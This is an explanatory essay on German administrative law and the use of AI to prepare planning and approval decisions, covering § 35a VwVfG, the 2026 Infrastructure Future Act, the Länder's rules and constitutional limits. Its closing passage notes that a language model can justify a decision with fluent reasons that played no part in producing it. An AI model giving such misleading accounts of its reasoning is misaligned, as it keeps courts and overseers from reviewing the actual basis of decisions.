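# AI that prepares planning and approval decisions for officials in German public administration

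## What German authorities decide when they approve a project

In Germany, anyone who wants to build a motorway, a gas pipeline or a chemical plant needs approval from a public authority. Officials read the application, with its maps, engineering drawings, noise forecasts and wildlife surveys. They ask other authorities and the public for comments, check whether the project complies with state, federal and European law, and write a decision with reasons. A few authorities now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. The software analyses the documents, checks them against legal requirements and drafts text, and an official then decides. Hamburg does this for pipelines in the planned national hydrogen network, and North Rhine-Westphalia for industrial plants, according to *Stand der Umsetzung des Pakts für Planungs-, Genehmigungs- und Umsetzungsbeschleunigung* (2026), a progress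 report by the federal government and the Länder (federal states).

The share of the work that software can take over depends in part on what kind of decision an approval is, and German administrative law has precise categories for these decisions.

### Four kinds of decision

An approval is an administrative act (Verwaltungsakt), a binding decision by an authority in an individual case. The federal Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) defines the term in § 35, and the Länder have largely parallel laws. Building permits, student grants and orders to close an unhygienic restaurant kitchen are all administrative acts, and so are refusals. An administrative act that contains a legal mistake generally remains binding until the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it, unless the mistake is glaring. People usually have one month to challenge an administrative act.

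Administrative acts differ in how much choice the law leaves to the authority. In a bound decision (gebundene Entscheidung), the law leaves none. If an applicant for a driving licence is old enough, has passed the tests and is fit to drive, the authority must issue the licence, even if the official thinks there are too many cars on the road.

Discretion (Ermessen) is the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. A café owner who wants to put tables on the pavement needs a permit, and the town may grant it, refuse it, or allow four tables instead of ten. The town must use this freedom for the purpose of the law, here the safe and fair use of the street, and must treat similar cafés alike. A court checks whether the town respected those limits but does not decide how many tables would have been best.

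A margin of assessment (Beurteilungsspielraum) applies at an earlier step, when an authority decides whether a vague legal condition is met. The standard example is an exam grade. A court cannot judge years later whether an essay was "satisfactory" without the other candidates' essays for comparison. Judges therefore leave the grade itself alone and check whether the examiners followed the procedure, got the facts right and refrained from marking a defensible answer as wrong. Such margins are exceptions. Courts fully review how authorities apply most vague terms, such as the "reliability" that trade law demands of a shopkeeper.

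Weighing (Abwägung) is a kind of discretion specific to planning. An authority planning a bypass around a village might have to choose between a route close to a housing estate, one that cuts a farm in two, and one that crosses a wet meadow where lapwings breed. The law does not prescribe a route, so the authority has to identify the public and private interests each route affects, decide how much weight each interest deserves, and strike a balance that is not out of proportion to any of them. Some rules cannot be weighed against other interests. For example, residents are entitled to protection where traffic noise exceeds the legal limits, however useful the road is.

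These large projects fall mainly into two groups. A permit for an industrial plant under the Federal Immission Control Act (Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz, BImSchG), the law on air pollution, noise and similar effects, is a bound decision, meaning that the authority must grant it if the plant meets the legal requirements. Establishing whether the plant meets them can still be difficult and may take many expert reports. Motorways, railways and large pipelines go through planning approval (Planfeststellung), a procedure in which the authority weighs the competing interests and approves the project as a whole. This approval replaces most of the separate permits the project would otherwise need, so a single decision covers strict limits, vague terms and discretionary exemptions from other fields of law.

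### From application to lawsuit

Planning approval is the most elaborate of these procedures. Parliament rewrote its rules in the VwVfG in summer 2026, and the steps and deadlines below come from the adopted text of the Infrastructure Future Act (Bundestag, *Infrastruktur-Zukunftsgesetz*, 2026).

The applicant, or project sponsor (Vorhabenträger), is typically a public company such as Autobahn GmbH, which builds the federal motorways, or a network operator. It submits a complete plan electronically to the planning approval authority, which is the Federal Railway Authority for federal railways and a Land authority for many other projects. The plan's drawings and explanations show the project, the reason for it, and the land and installations it affects. Sponsors usually add environmental and noise studies. The law sets no fixed number of documents because the authority decides their type and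 extent. The file grows as comments, replies and revised drawings arrive. Sponsors also split long routes into sections, each with its own plan and procedure.

The authority then has one month to check whether the documents are complete. If something is missing or obviously wrong, it has to press the sponsor to add or correct it.

Once the plan is complete, the authority publishes it online within three weeks and leaves it there for a month. People whose interests the project affects, and recognised associations such as environmental groups, can object until six weeks after publication began, in principle only electronically. Late objections are excluded unless they rest on special private-law titles. At the same time, the authority asks other public bodies for their opinions, for instance on nature protection, water or monuments, and gives them at most three months. It must still consider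 late opinions from these bodies if they matter for the lawfulness of the decision, or if it knew or should have known of the concern anyway, so closing the file at the deadline is a legal risk.

Next, officials sort the objections and obtain the sponsor's answers. The authority may hold a meeting at which the sponsor, the objectors and the other public bodies discuss the plan. If it does, it must finish this stage within three months of the end of the consultation.

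Officials then carry out the legal assessment. They examine whether the project is justified, whether it respects the strict limits on matters such as noise, water and protected species, and whether the weighing of competing interests favours it. This step involves all four kinds of decision. There is a right answer to whether a noise value exceeds a limit, but no statute can settle whether a farmer must give up a field.

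The authority issues a written decision with reasons, called the planning approval decision (Planfeststellungsbeschluss). It must rule on all objections that the parties did not settle, though it may summarise those that carry no legal weight. It also orders protective measures such as noise barriers, or financial compensation where such measures are not feasible. It then publishes the decision for two weeks, after which the decision counts as delivered to everyone concerned.

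Residents, municipalities and associations can challenge an approval in court. Cases about many large projects go straight to the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for such disputes. The average case there took about 10.5 months in 2023 and about 8.5 months in 2025, according to the federal government. If the judges find an error that the authority can correct, they normally suspend the approval until the authority has corrected it, rather than annul the approval.

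Industrial plants pass through similar stages under the BImSchG, with less public participation for smaller plants. These rules are also changing. A July 2026 cabinet report on cutting red tape (Bundesregierung 2026) lists a reform that simplifies procedures in many branches of industry and raises the thresholds above which a plant needs an environmental impact assessment (a formal study of a project's effects on the environment).

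### How long it takes, and why governments want AI

The statutory periods for checking, publishing, consulting and discussing add up to a little under eight months, even if they run one after another. Real procedures can last much longer. The law now requires a decision within four years for certain rail, road and waterway projects in European transport corridors, which suggests what counts as an ambitious deadline for the largest projects. Most of the time in long procedures falls outside the periods for comments from the public and other authorities, and is spent assembling and correcting documents, commissioning studies, working through objections and writing.

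The worst cases are far slower. According to the Bundestag's account of its debates on the Act, *Parlament entscheidet über Infrastruktur-Zukunftsgesetz* (2026), the Social Democrat Dirk Vöpel cited the rail link from the port of Rotterdam into Germany. The Dutch built their part between 1998 and 2007. The German line from Emmerich to Oberhausen has twelve planning approval sections. Work began in January 2017, some sections still lacked approval in February 2026, and Vöpel expected no completion before 2035. He chose this case to make a point, so it is weak evidence about the average.

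Official figures show improvement elsewhere. The average approval time for wind turbines fell by around 20% from 2024 to 2025, and the number of new approvals rose by around 18%. By the end of September 2025, authorities had approved about 5,140 kilometres of power lines, 45% more than a year earlier. The government attributes these gains to changes in the law and does not mention AI in its explanation.

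Those changes are part of the Pact for Accelerating Planning, Approval and Implementation, which the federal and state governments agreed on 6 November 2023. In it, Bund und Länder (2023) explain why procedures are slow. Other public bodies often deliver their opinions late despite statutory deadlines. Facts change during the procedure, and the sponsor has to update its studies. There are too few qualified experts for some surveys, and copyright prevents sponsors from reusing data collected for a similar project nearby. The pact also treats adequate staffing and better personnel organisation as central to faster procedures. Since then the governments have tried further training, pools of staff who can move between authorities, and recruitment campaigns to make public service more attractive.

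The use of AI for approvals was one of many measures in the programme. By June 2026 the governments had started 93% of all measures and completed 60% of those. Two Länder considered the AI measure complete, and eleven had started it. The government, which promotes the AI systems in Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia, states that they analyse application documents within a few hours, replacing months of manual checking. This claim covers only one step of the procedure and does not show how much sooner authorities reach a decision.

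The causes of delay listed in the pact are a reason for caution about how much software can speed up approvals. Software can reduce the time officials spend reading, comparing and drafting, which matters a great deal where an authority cannot fill its posts, but it cannot make a water authority respond on time or survey the bats in a forest.

### What the Infrastructure Future Act changed

The government argued for the Act in its bill of February 2026, *Entwurf eines Infrastruktur-Zukunftsgesetzes* (2026), on the grounds that slow procedures were delaying urgent repairs and new construction. The Bundestag adopted an amended version on 26 June. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, consented on 10 July, according to its resolution, *Infrastruktur-Zukunftsgesetz* (2026). The Act was published in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July, and most provisions took effect the next day, according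 to the law firm Freshfields in *Getting ready to keep up the pace* (2026). Changes to nature conservation law take effect on 1 February 2027.

The largest practical change to planning approval is that it becomes digital by default, from the submission of the plan to the publication of the decision. Federal and state governments must also link their administrative portals by the end of 2027. Digitisation matters for AI because software can work far more easily with orderly electronic files than with scanned folders. The rules on submission, hearing and decision do not mention AI, but the Federal Ministry of Transport refers to AI-supported handling of objections, according to *9. BTF Gesetzesvorhaben* (2026), slides by the environmental research institute UfU. In the slides, UfU also criticises the Act for weakening environmental assessments and, with them, participation rights.

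Deadlines changed less than the publicity suggests. BDB's *Infrastruktur-Zukunftsgesetz*, a briefing by an association of architects and engineers, says the periods are getting shorter, but the old law also gave the public a month for inspection plus two weeks for objections, and other public bodies at most three months. The period did get shorter for projects with an environmental impact assessment, where the public used to have until one month after the inspection period to object and now has the same six weeks as for other projects. The one-month completeness check is now an explicit duty. The discussion meeting used to be compulsory in the general procedure, though optional for some kinds of project, and now takes place only if the authority sees a reason for it.

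The Act also lets the sponsor ask the authority to freeze the facts and the law at a cut-off date, normally the end of the discussion or, if there is no discussion, six months after the objection period. The freeze lapses twelve months after that date. The freeze addresses the endless updating criticised in the pact, and its expiry puts some pressure on the authority to write its decision within a year.

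Many works on existing railways, including electrification, noise barriers and platforms, no longer need planning approval if they require no environmental impact assessment. The Act also declares a long list of transport projects to be in the "overriding public interest", which gives them more weight against competing interests. This does not guarantee approval, and officials still have to identify, assess and document the reasons against a project.

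A new provision, § 73d VwVfG, allows an authority to hire an outside project manager, with the sponsor's agreement, to prepare and carry out steps of the procedure. These steps include checking the quality of the application, making a first evaluation of the comments received and drafting decisions. Some sector laws already allowed this, and the Act now makes it part of the general procedure. German law thus lets someone other than the authority write the draft, as long as the authority itself decides on the application. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to software, because an official can question a project manager and a court can hear one as a witness.

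Both old and new rules will be in use for some time. For procedures that start by the end of 2027, the authority may apply the old rules to all steps or to individual steps. For railways, waterways and trams, this option runs until the end of 2028. State authorities generally follow their own state's procedure act. Some of these acts refer to the current federal text, while others contain a copy that changes only when the state parliament amends it.

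Estimates of what the Act will save vary widely. The transport minister, Patrick Schnieder, told the Bundestag that, according to experts, digitalisation could cut procedure time by up to 30%. The bill put the measurable savings for public administration at about €10.3 million a year, with further savings that could not yet be quantified. Neither figure shows how much of the saving would come from AI.

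### How far a machine can be involved

Discussions about "AI in approvals" often go wrong because people use the term for very different things. Placing each use on a scale helps.

| Level | What the software does | What the official does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistance | Translates, searches or summarises, without assessing the case | All the work on the case itself | Summary of a long court ruling |
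| Decision preparation | Checks the file, gathers facts, compares them with the law, drafts text | Examines the results and decides | List of missing documents; draft permit with reasons |
| Partial automation | Settles some parts of the decision on its own | Decides the rest | Fee that goes into the permit without a check |
| Full automation | Produces and issues the whole administrative act | Nothing in the individual case | Routine tax assessment |

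The AI systems that German approval authorities are now introducing are at the level of decision preparation. They include SPARK, software for checking applications developed by the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS). Nobody seriously objects to a translation tool, and hardly anyone proposes that a computer should approve a motorway alone, so the legal and political dispute is about where between these two an approval may lie. The answer can differ from step to step. A completeness check resembles a bound decision and could be automated quite far, while weighing a farm against a bypass could not be automated nearly as easily. The statutory test for full automation depends heavily on this difference.

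The boundary between preparation and partial automation is also less firm in practice than in a table. If an official receives a 200-page draft, reads only the summary and signs, a human has formally made the decision, but the software has in substance settled every point the official did not look at.

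## When German law lets a machine decide alone

Since 1 January 2017, § 35a of the VwVfG has allowed German authorities to issue some administrative acts "entirely by automatic devices", without any official working on the case. A legal provision must permit full automation for that type of decision, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The term "automatic devices" is broad enough to cover both a program that calculates a fee and a language model that writes a permit.

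The wording is still the original one, and Lexmea's online edition of the Act, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, carried it in April 2026. A bill of January 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, gives July 2024 as the date of the latest amendment to the VwVfG, so Parliament did not amend the Act in 2025. The Bundestag passed the bill on 21 May 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026). The bill's changes to the VwVfG concern electronic communication, early public participation and deemed approval, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The Infrastructure Future Act followed in the summer and rewrote the rules on planning approval.

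§ 35a may change soon. In November 2026 the Interior Ministry drafted a reform that would drop the need for an authorising provision and let each authority choose full automation itself, as Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* reports. The ministry wanted the cabinet to adopt the draft on 2 December. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Behördenwirrwarr und Berichte* (2026), an overview of that day's package, does not include it. *Bürokratieabbau*, an article on the investor site aktiencheck.de, cites Reuters as saying the cabinet is expected to take it up a week later. Parliament would still have to pass the reform, so both conditions apply for now.

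### How a tax bill produced the general rule

The argument about automated decisions is much older than § 35a. Ludwigs and Velling trace it in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (2023) to the 1950s, when authorities began using mainframe computers for mass procedures. Critics, including the lawyer Zeidler in 1959, held that an administrative act requires an exercise of human will, which a machine cannot supply. Hans Peter Bull, who later became the first federal data protection commissioner, replied in 1964 that officials exercise their will when they decide to hand a type of procedure over to the machine, so the results are the authority's own. Ludwigs and Velling find Bull's answer convincing, and the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia reached the same conclusion in 2021.

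The VwVfG of 1976 did not address whether a machine could decide alone. It relaxed the duties to hear the person concerned, sign the decision and give reasons when an authority issued an administrative act "with the help of" automatic devices. Legal writers say that in the typical case of that period, an official established the facts and a machine then applied the law to them.

Parliament settled the legal status of fully automated decisions during a tax reform. The government's bill of December 2015 contained a rule on fully automated tax assessments. In May 2016 the Bundestag's Finance Committee proposed matching rules for social administration and for the VwVfG, so that the three codes would develop in parallel. The rules were meant to speed up administration and lower costs. § 35a VwVfG confirmed that fully automated administrative acts exist in law but confined them to a small area.

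### The authorising provision

An authority may fully automate a decision only if an act of parliament, an ordinance or a by-law permits it. An internal guideline is not enough. Automating decisions that matter greatly for people's fundamental rights requires an act of parliament. The provision that permits automation does not have to mention § 35a. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, and one of its exceptions also depends on a legal provision.

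Such provisions exist mainly for standardised procedures with very large numbers of similar cases. The Road Traffic Act allows fully automated decisions in online vehicle registration, and the federal government gradually extended this to all the standard transactions that private owners need. Since June 2020 the state treaty on the broadcasting contribution, the charge that funds public broadcasters, has allowed fully automated payment notices. Pipeline approvals have little in common with these decisions, because every file is different and many people besides the applicant have something at stake.

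### No discretion and no margin of assessment

This condition restricts § 35a to bound decisions. The Finance Committee reasoned that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require a human will. Legal scholars disagree about how strictly to apply the condition in borderline cases.

One dispute concerns cases where officials have discretion in principle but only one outcome is lawful. Suppose a town's guidelines grant every café up to four tables wherever the pavement is wide enough, and the town has always followed them. Equal treatment then obliges it to grant the next such application. Most of the commentators Ludwigs and Velling discuss would allow full automation here because the decision is in substance a bound one, though a minority would not. Ludwigs and Velling agree with the majority, but only if the single outcome follows from guidelines or other general reasons.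 If it follows from the peculiarities of one case, somebody has to recognise those peculiarities. In 2023 they thought algorithms could not do this for the time being, a judgement that is now more dated than the legal argument. Full automation is also ruled out where a law prescribes the normal outcome but allows exceptions, because each case must be checked for whether it is an exception.

Courts review most vague legal terms in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment and § 35a does not exclude these terms from full automation. Several scholars would still exclude those that are hard to apply. They argue that the law keeps machines away from margins of assessment because the underlying concepts are complex, and that full court review does not make a concept simpler. Ludwigs and Velling object that neither the wording nor the history of § 35a supports this extension. However, they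 expect the dispute to make little practical difference, because the duty to consider individual facts will usually be an obstacle to full automation in complex cases anyway.

The exclusion of discretionary decisions from full automation binds authorities, but it is only a warning to lawmakers. The VwVfG gives way to more specific laws, so parliament can allow full automation of such decisions in a particular field, as long as it respects the constitution.

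### Facts the form did not ask for

In the same reform, parliament added a sentence to § 24 VwVfG, the provision that obliges authorities to investigate the facts of a case on their own initiative. The new sentence requires an authority that uses automatic devices to issue administrative acts to consider facts reported by the party that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would not pick up. Baden-Württemberg's state parliament adopted the same sentence together with its own § 35a (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

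In practice, the system needs a way to hand cases to an official. For example, a vehicle owner may write that the registered keeper died last week, and the form may have no field for this. The authority then has to take the case out of the automated process and have an official look at it. If the fact turns out not to affect the result, the case can go back.

The duty under § 24 also matters for AI that only prepares decisions. Ludwigs and Velling cite several authors who apply it to partly automated procedures, and the wording supports them because it mentions the use of automatic devices without requiring full automation. In a planning procedure, hundreds of residents may describe facts that no study recorded, such as a spring that appears only in wet years. If software sorts these objections into standard categories and omits the spring, the authority risks breaching § 24, even though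 an official signs the decision.

### Why tax offices have more freedom

§ 35a does not apply to procedures under the tax and social codes, which are governed by § 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung) and § 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code. Both allow full automation without a separate authorising provision, as long as there is no reason for an official to work on the individual case. In her lecture slides *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, the administrative law professor Guckelberger (2024) notes that the authority has discretion over whether to automate, and describes tax and social procedures as particularly suited to automation.

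Tax assessment is by far the most important use. Taxpayers supply their data in a structured form, employers and banks report much of it as well, and the law fixes the amount of tax. The return also has a field for information that taxpayers think an official should consider, and if they use it for that purpose, the tax office may not assess the return automatically. In social law, the standard example is adjusting current benefits when rates change.

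The test in the tax and social codes is looser than § 35a on authorisation but can be stricter on substance. The Finance Committee's explanation of § 31a states that an official must also step in when a machine cannot apply the legal criteria to the facts. A vague legal term that is difficult to apply can therefore be a reason to involve an official in a tax or social case. Under § 35a, the same term is an obstacle to full automation only if one accepts the extension that Ludwigs and Velling reject.

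### A motorway, a wind farm and a house

Three approvals show how differently the conditions work. Each example assumes that the software is good and that the authority wants it to issue the decision alone.

Planning approval for a new section of motorway cannot be fully automated, because § 35a excludes decisions that involve discretion. The authority has to weigh competing interests such as farmland, quiet for residents and lapwing habitat, and legal commentary treats this planning discretion as discretion within the meaning of § 35a. Some parts of the decision, such as compliance with a noise limit, are bound, but the planning approval decision is one administrative act, and it is fully automated only if no part of it needs an official's judgement. There is also no provision authorising automation, and adding one that merely permits it within the limits of § 35a would not remove the obstacle.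 Parliament would have to override the exclusion of discretion for road planning, and the courts would then have to consider whether the constitution allows it. Even the Interior Ministry's draft keeps an exception for complex weighing decisions.

The result is closer for a wind farm or a factory, because § 6 of the BImSchG makes the core of the decision a bound one. But the authority often has discretion over the conditions of the permit. It may require turbines to stop on warm, still nights when bats are hunting, or require the operator to measure the noise after a year of operation. § 12 allows such conditions as far as they are necessary to ensure compliance, and the authority often has to choose between several that would do. The permit also covers most of the other approvals that the plant needs. If one of them is an exemption from the local development plan, the authority has discretion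 there as well.

Contested ecological judgements are the hardest to classify. Biologists may disagree, for example, about how much a planned turbine near red kite nests increases the risk of collision. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on such disputes, after authorities had refused permits to wind companies because of red kites. It held that where science has no settled answer, judges may base their ruling on the authority's assessment if that assessment is plausible. The court attributed this restraint to the limits of scientific knowledge, and expressly not to a power that the law had given the authority. On this view the ecological question involves no margin of assessment in the strict sense, so § 35a does not rule out automating it. Those who would extend the exclusion in § 35a to difficult vague terms reach the opposite result. Since 2022 federal law has also set standard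 distances between turbines and the nests of certain birds, which brings some of these disputes closer to questions of measurement.

If a plant needs only standard conditions, all prescribed by general guidelines, its approval might therefore meet the requirement that the decision involve no discretion. Full automation would still need a legal provision authorising it, and the BImSchG contains none comparable to the rule for vehicle registration.

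The building codes of the Länder oblige the authority to grant an ordinary building permit if the project complies with the rules that the authority has to check. For a detached house in an area with a detailed development plan, many of these rules set numerical limits, such as those on height, built-up area and distance from the boundary. Without a development plan, the house must fit in with its surroundings. This requirement is vague, but courts review its application in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment. The authority has discretion only when the owner wants something that the rules do not allow, such as a roof half a metre too high.

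Software therefore cannot issue a plain building permit alone, because no provision authorises it to. A Land could add that authorisation to its building code in one sentence. Software could then, in principle, issue permits for standard houses within the existing limits of § 35a. Officials would decide cases that involve exemptions or unusual facts raised by neighbours.

### Does a click make it a human decision?

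§ 35a would have little effect if an authority could avoid it by having an official press a button at the end. Whether it can do so depends on interpretation, because the VwVfG defines neither "fully" nor partly automated acts.

Ludwigs and Velling distinguish partly from fully automated procedures by who deals with the facts. In a partly automated procedure an official still prepares them, while in a fully automated one the algorithm also collects, evaluates and verifies them. An act remains fully automated if an official corrects a date or an address without changing the content of the decision. The act also remains fully automated if a clerk prints and posts the decision, because delivery comes after the decision. An act is no longer fully automated if the system passes the case to an official for final processing. Some systems do this with every refusal of a benefit, so only favourable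 decisions are fully automated.

By this reasoning, § 35a should fairly clearly apply when an official selects fifty finished permits in a list and presses "release" without opening any. The click has no influence on their content and only sends them out, like posting a letter. If the click counted as a human decision, an authority could avoid both conditions by adding a button to the software, even for discretionary decisions, where parliament specifically wanted a human will.

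A serious counterargument is that the official had the power to refuse and accepted responsibility by releasing the permits. It is hard to establish what an official was thinking, and the law has never set a minimum time for reading a file. Officials signed colleagues' drafts after a quick glance long before AI, and nobody called those decisions automated. If a decision's status depended on how attentive the official was, the status of thousands of decisions would be uncertain.

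When an official signs a colleague's draft, at least one person has worked on the individual case. When software reads the application and writes the decision, the official who clicks may be the only person involved. Whether the official changed the draft cannot be the only test, because someone who studies a draft for two days and finds nothing to correct has still made the decision. The test must be whether the official examined the case and could have decided otherwise. This is a sensible reading of § 35a, but it is hard to prove from the file that an official met the test, so it matters what officials must do and record in practice.

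Legal scholars disagree in a similar way about machine-marked multiple-choice exams, which existed long before 2017 without an authorising provision. Some would exempt them from § 35a, arguing that they pose none of the dangers the rule addresses. Others first ask whether the machine's marking is itself the decision on the candidate or only prepares it. The same question arises for a permit drafted by software.

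AI also challenges the older understanding of partial automation, because approval software now extracts the facts from the documents itself. The official's work moves to the end of the procedure, where it can most easily become a formality. In 2023, Ludwigs and Velling wrote that the administration had not yet reached the stage of self-learning algorithms, whose results they expected to be much harder to trace than those of conventional programs.

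### How the Länder differ

State authorities apply their own state's procedure act even when the substantive law, such as the BImSchG, is federal. Federal and state parliaments try to keep the federal and state procedure acts identical. The Bundesregierung (2023) explained in an earlier bill that this ensures uniform interpretation, because the Federal Administrative Court can review the application of a state's procedure act only where its wording matches the federal text. Ludwigs and Velling surveyed the Länder in 2023 and found four different approaches to full automation. The last column of the table adds what would happen if parliament changed the federal § 35a.

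| Approach | Länder | Effect of a change to the federal text |
|---|---|---|
| Own copy of § 35a | Baden-Württemberg, Hamburg, Hesse, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, North Rhine-Westphalia, Saarland, Schleswig-Holstein | None until the state parliament follows |
| Reference to the current federal Act | Berlin, Brandenburg, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt | Applies automatically |
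| No rule in the general procedure act | Bremen, Thuringia | None |
| Separate rules in a digital act | Bavaria | None |

Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia, where authorities already use AI for pipelines and industrial plants, both have their own copy of the federal rule. Lexmea's *VwVfG NRW Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz NRW* has the same sentence as the federal Act. In Bremen and Thuringia, full automation was probably unlawful unless a special law allowed it. Ludwigs and Velling base this conclusion on the GDPR, which requires a legal basis in any case, and make an exception for long-established automation such as traffic lights.

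Schleswig-Holstein differs from the federal model more in form than in substance. Its version of § 35a is § 106a of its State Administration Act. In March 2022 the state also passed a separate law on the use of information technology in the administration (IT-Einsatz-Gesetz), and § 2 of that law contains a limit that corresponds to the exclusion of discretion and margins of assessment. A parliament that wanted to relax the restriction would therefore have to consider both laws.

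Bavaria has gone the furthest, with a Digital Act of July 2022 that did not copy § 35a. The Act requires authorities to check fully automated systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to provide suitable controls and legal protection when they use AI. Immediate enforcement of a fully automated act needs a statutory basis. Ludwigs and Velling point out that neither the wording nor the official explanation ruled out discretionary decisions.

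The state parliament has now passed a fifth modernisation act, which allows AI to make discretionary decisions. According to dpa's *Was darf KI?*, officials previously had to make all such decisions themselves. That may well describe the practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the open wording of 2022. The state government's examples are simple building permits, event permits and vehicle registration. It has not yet decided where and when authorities will use the new power. Because Bavaria's wording differs from that of the federal Act, Bavarian courts will largely decide how to interpret it.

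People who receive such a decision in Bavaria may be unable to have an official review it. In many other procedures, the recipient of an administrative act can first file an objection, and the administration then re-examines the case. Bavaria has largely abolished this step, so most people can only sue, as Abendzeitung's *Richter KI* noted while the bill was pending. A working group of lawyers in the governing CSU has suggested reopening the objection procedure for automated decisions, which would guarantee a human review before a case reaches court.

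At the end of June 2026, the Bundestag passed a law that lets federal authorities temporarily depart from federal law to test new technologies or procedures, according to the netzpolitik.org article *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*. It is unclear whether an authority could use this law to suspend § 35a for a trial.

### When silence counts as approval

German law also allows an application to be granted without a decision by a person or a machine. Under deemed approval (Genehmigungsfiktion), an application counts as granted if the authority has not decided by a deadline. The general rules are in § 42a VwVfG. So far they apply only where a specific law orders deemed approval, as some Länder do for certain building permits. The period is normally three months from the arrival of the complete documents, and the authority may extend it once if the case is difficult. The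 version the Bundestag passed in May 2026 keeps this period and gives applicants the right to a certificate that their documents are complete.

Deemed approval falls outside § 35a because no machine issues a decision. A house owner can obtain a building permit this way even if nobody has opened the file, while software that has checked every measurement may not issue the same permit. This is partly because deemed approval can only favour the applicant, whereas a machine that decides alone could also refuse or impose conditions. But deemed approval does not protect the neighbours, and it leaves no reasons that they could examine before going to court.

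In 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled against Belgium that tacit permits are incompatible with the directive on environmental impact assessment, because the authority must examine each project individually. Large motorways, pipelines and plants therefore cannot receive deemed approval, regardless of what the VwVfG provides.

For smaller projects, the rule may soon become much more common. A June progress report by the Bundesregierung (2026) lists a plan to make it the default in the VwVfG instead of the exception. Under the Interior Ministry's November draft, any permit would count as granted three months after the complete documents arrive, unless a law provides otherwise. Documents would count as complete one month after the application reaches the authority. The governing coalition had agreed in July on four months. The Federation of German Industries supports the idea but fears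 that exceptions will weaken it.

If this becomes law, an authority that overlooks a missing noise study for a month would have to treat the file as complete, and three months later the project could have its permit. Software that lists missing documents within hours would then be much more useful. Officials would also have a strong reason to accept a draft decision without studying it, because signing quickly would at least let them attach conditions. If they missed the deadline, the project would get its permit without any.

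## Why the decision is kept with a human, and who disagrees

Parliament can remove the exclusion of discretionary decisions from § 35a, so lawyers who want to keep the decision with an official usually look to the constitution, which is much harder to change. The Basic Law (Grundgesetz) of 1949 has no article stating that a human must decide administrative cases, so lawyers derive limits on automation from several other articles. Some of these limits rule out only machines that work unpredictably, or only certain decisions, but one, read strictly, would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

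### Tracing public power back to the voters

Under Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court concludes that every official decision must trace back to the voters, and it recognises two links. Officials have a personal link to the voters because voters elect a parliament, the parliament elects the head of government, and that government's ministries appoint the officials. The substantive link controls the content of decisions, because parliament passes the statutes that officials apply, and a minister can instruct officials and must answer to parliament for the results. The Court considers both links together, so a strong one can partly make up for a weak one.

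Nobody appoints a computer program to public office, so a program that decides alone lacks the personal link. But its substantive link can be very strong. A program that calculates a fee, for example, applies the statute the same way every day, whereas a tired official might not.

Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a 2026 bill on automated decisions, summarise the Austrian Constitutional Court's case law on computer-generated decisions. In 1980 the court held that such a decision expresses the authority's will if the responsible official approves the printout, or if the authority has approved the program and the staff operating it have no room to decide anything. In 1987 it added that a decision need not originate in the thinking of a particular person, but the authority named on it must have caused it and must actually have a determining influence on how the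 computer produces it. This case law does not bind German courts, but the test of determining influence fits the German idea of legitimacy well.

Software that follows fixed rules passes this test easily, because whoever approves the rules approves every result in advance. Machine learning systems have more difficulty, because they derive their behaviour from data and nobody wrote down the rule that settled a particular case. In a 2023 ruling on police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg, the German Constitutional Court similarly warned that self-learning systems could move away from what humans had programmed and that the state could lose control over them. The argument from democracy therefore rules out systems whose results the authority cannot predict reasonably well and systems whose behaviour a supplier can change without asking.

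The type of decision also matters. Statutes settle most of a factory permit but very little of the choice between two motorway routes, so the legitimacy of the route decision depends more on the official who makes it and the minister who answers for that official. A minister can explain to parliament why an official preferred the route through the wet meadow. If a model had chosen it, the minister could explain how the authority had tested the model, which is a weaker answer.

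Article 33(4) can hardly forbid any single automated decision, though it looks like a simpler argument for keeping a human. It requires the state to entrust the permanent exercise of sovereign powers "as a rule" to people in a public-law relationship of service and loyalty, which means career civil servants. Software cannot enter such a relationship, but the drafters were deciding which people should hold these posts, and the words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions. In 2012 the Constitutional Court accepted such an exception for publicly owned secure psychiatric hospitals in Hesse that operate as private companies, although their staff may restrain patients. Many officials who handle permits are ordinary public employees without civil servant status. Article 33(4) could become an obstacle if an authority handed a whole field of permits to a system and kept no civil servants who understood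 it.

### Reasons that a court can check

Article 19(4) guarantees access to a court to anyone whose rights a public authority has violated, but it does not guarantee that an official makes the original decision. Citizens can still sue when a machine decides, because the defendant is the public body and not the official. Alexander Roßnagel, Hesse's data protection commissioner, therefore overstated the problem when he told the Hessian parliament's digital committee on 6 November 2025 that citizens have no legal protection left in such cases (Hessischer Landtag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2025). But he was right that when an official decides with the help of AI, somebody is responsible for the case and citizens can bring their concerns to that person. With full automation, responsibility moves back to whoever developed or introduced the system.

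Courts must also be able to review the decision. Judges can work out the right answer to a bound decision, such as a factory permit, even if the authority's reasons were poor, but when they review a discretionary decision, the written reasons are their main evidence of how the authority made its choice. A language model can justify a refusal with fluent reasons that played no part in producing it, so a court relying on them would not be reviewing the actual basis for the decision.

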